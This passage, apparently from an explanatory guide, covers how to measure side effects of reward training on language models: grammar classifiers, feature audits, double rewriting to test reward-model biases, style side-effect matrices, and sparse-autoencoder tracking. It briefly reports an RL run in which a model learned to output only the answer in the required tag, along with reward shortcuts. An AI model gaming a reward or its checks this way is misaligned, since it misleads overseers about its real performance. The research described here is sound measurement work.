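Acceptability classifiers judge grammar more directly. Many are trained on CoLA, a collection of over 10,000 example sentences from the linguistics literature, introduced in *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018). Those sentences have little in common with film reviews or chat. *RoMe* (2022), a measure of text quality, includes a CoLA classifier that correctly judged 80.6% of sentences from sources it had not trained on. Accepting every sentence from such sources would be correct about 69% of the time. On *JCoLA* (2023), a similar Japanese collection, several models beat people on a set of sentences mostly from textbooks, but none did on sentences from journal articles.

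A classifier made for the right kind of text still misclassifies some sentences. Liu and colleagues' classifier accepted "yes a banana puppy" and "we will shall we put it all together?" as grammatical but rejected "can't find it" and "come down the street", which are normal in conversation. A few published examples can't establish an error rate, but they do suggest that a generator would score as less grammatical if it started giving more commands or leaving out "I".

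An error-correction model rewrites a text, and researchers treat its changes as a sign of errors. It can leave well-formed nonsense unchanged, and it may "correct" a dialect or a matter of taste. Human raters catch nonsense but, as with the film reviews, can miss phrases that recur across outputs. They can also agree very little, as they did for chit-chat, and the table shows that their ratings depend on what they are asked.

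### A feature audit

Because no overall score is reliable, it makes sense to count specific features before and after training.

1. Write down the features before reading the outputs. The list might include length, punctuation, questions, hedges, common openings and endings, parts of speech, topics and markers of dialect.
2. Sample several replies per prompt from the reference model and from the trained generator, using the same prompts and sampling settings. Include training prompts as well as new ones.
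3. Count each feature, average the counts for each prompt, and subtract the reference model's average from the generator's.
4. Report the change in length, then compare the other features at equal length, for example within groups of replies that are about equally long.
5. Correct for the number of tests.
6. Report the size of each change, and check any pattern discovered by reading on a fresh set of samples.

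Testing a model only on new prompts can miss a side effect. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics run in which replies to the training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9, because the model had learned to write just the answer in its required tag. On other problems it still wrote solutions of normal length.

Step 3 averages by prompt because replies to the same prompt resemble each other. Treating 500 replies to 100 prompts as 500 independent observations makes chance differences look more like real ones.

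Comparing replies of equal length can hide part of a change. If a generator drops its hedges, its replies get shorter, and such a comparison will understate how much hedging was lost. The report should therefore include the uncorrected counts as well.

With 40 features and a 5% significance level, about two will appear to have changed even if training did nothing. Holm's correction sorts the p-values (each the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed). It compares the smallest with 0.05/40, the next with 0.05/39, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Significance doesn't measure the size of a change, which is why the feature tests on persuasive text were hard to interpret.

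Macocco and colleagues look for changes that nobody thought to list by computing the KL divergence between the shares of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech before and after an intervention. A large value means that sentence construction has changed, and comparing the individual shares shows how.

### Editing one feature and rescoring

A feature can spread without earning any reward, as exclamation marks did in the example with praise. To find out whether the classifier rewards a feature, researchers can change only that feature in a text and score both versions. A short program can delete exclamation marks, but changing sentiment or formality requires a language model, which often changes other things too. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls perfect rewrites of this kind intractable and uses approximations instead.

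In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) correct for unrequested changes by rewriting twice, as Bharadwaj and colleagues do. In one test, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change the first letter. A public reward model scored the versions of one review as follows.

| Version | Begins with | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | vowel | yes | −7.6 |
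| First rewrite | consonant | no | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | vowel | no | −5.6 |

In the first rewrite, GPT-4o also fixed the typos, so comparing it with the original makes an opening vowel appear to lower the score by two points. Both rewrites lack typos, and comparing them gives the right answer, zero.

Reber and colleagues also treated a sentiment classifier as a reward and measured the effect of length. As they increased the share of long reviews in the sample that were positive, the simple difference in average score between long and short reviews changed sharply, but the estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero. Double rewriting assumes that unrequested changes are about the same in both directions and that their effect on the score does not depend on the feature under test. Adding a feature can also change the score more than removing it, so both are worth testing. Rewriting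 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

On leading reward models, double rewriting gave much smaller estimates of the effect of length than simple averages did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. Simple averages over the generator's own outputs still help to predict which features will spread, because the covariance rule depends on correlation rather than causation. Double rewriting helps to choose a remedy, because retraining a classifier to ignore length will achieve little if the classifier already ignores it.

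### Styles that change together without a reward

Some shifts would happen no matter how a model was made friendlier. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured such shifts in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* by changing only the prompt. They took 13 common style words, such as "friendly", "expert" and "polite", from 125 papers on conversational agents. Eight models answered 100 everyday messages and 100 task requests, both with a neutral prompt and with prompts that asked for each style. The prompts also asked for a set number of words to keep lengths similar.

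A judge model then compared each styled reply with a neutral one on all 13 styles. This gives a 13-by-13 matrix for each model and type of message, with the requested style in the rows and the judged style in the columns. A cell at 50% means the request made no difference. When Llama 3.1 was asked to be friendly in everyday conversation, the judge rated its reply as more professional than the neutral one in only 37.6% of comparisons. Asking for friendliness significantly reduced professionalism in six of the eight models.

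The table covers the 156 cells in each matrix where the requested and judged styles differ.

| Measure | Average of 16 matrices | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from 50% | 16.6 points | 7.8–22.3 |
| Cells at least 10 points from 50% | 59.1% | 28.2–78.2% |
| Cells at least 10 points away and significant after Holm's correction | 55.8% | 26.3–73.1% |
| Variation explained by similarity of the two words | 12.9% | 8.2–17.1% |

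Large shifts in unrequested styles are therefore normal, and they are hard to predict from the meanings of the style words. Two styles can also affect each other differently. In everyday conversation, asking for helpful replies made them more outgoing, but asking for outgoing replies made them less helpful.

The matrix provides a baseline for the side effects of a classifier reward. Suppose a generator trained with a friendliness reward writes replies that are friendlier than neutral ones in 85% of comparisons, but more professional in only 25%. If the reference model's replies are more professional in 38% of comparisons when it is prompted to be equally friendly, the extra 13-point loss must have another explanation, such as a shortcut in the classifier. The baseline should come from the same reference model and judge, because the matrices vary so much.

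This comparison is limited because most chat models have already been through preference training, so a prompted shift may itself be a side effect of an earlier reward. The judge may also associate warmth with a lack of professionalism. A second judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with the first on 76% of individual comparisons, but their average results for each cell had a correlation of 0.98. Cho and colleagues note that agreement between models does not replace validation by people.

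### Tracking features inside the model

Counting features in text can miss changes that nobody thought to look for. In September 2026, Du and colleagues looked for changes in a model's internal activations instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a dictionary of features, many of which people can interpret. Separate dictionaries for each stage of training would not be comparable, so they trained a single dictionary on activations from the reference model and all later checkpoints. This let them follow the same 12,288 features through training.

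A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model received one point for each mathematics answer that was correct and inside the required wrapper. Only about ten features changed substantially, and most of them related to formatting. Features for arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps became stronger, while features for the objects and units in a problem became weaker. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

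Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 17.5% when answers had to be in the wrapper to count, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% when they didn't have to be. Adding the strengthened features to the untrained model's activations reproduced most of this pattern, which is good evidence that those features helped cause it. Much longer training did produce a real gain in correct answers.

Part of the formatting change was intended, because the reward required the wrapper. The experiments did not include a politeness or sentiment classifier, which might change quite different features. The method can also miss side effects, because the main measurements come from the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins, and the dictionary leaves about half of the variation in the activations unexplained.
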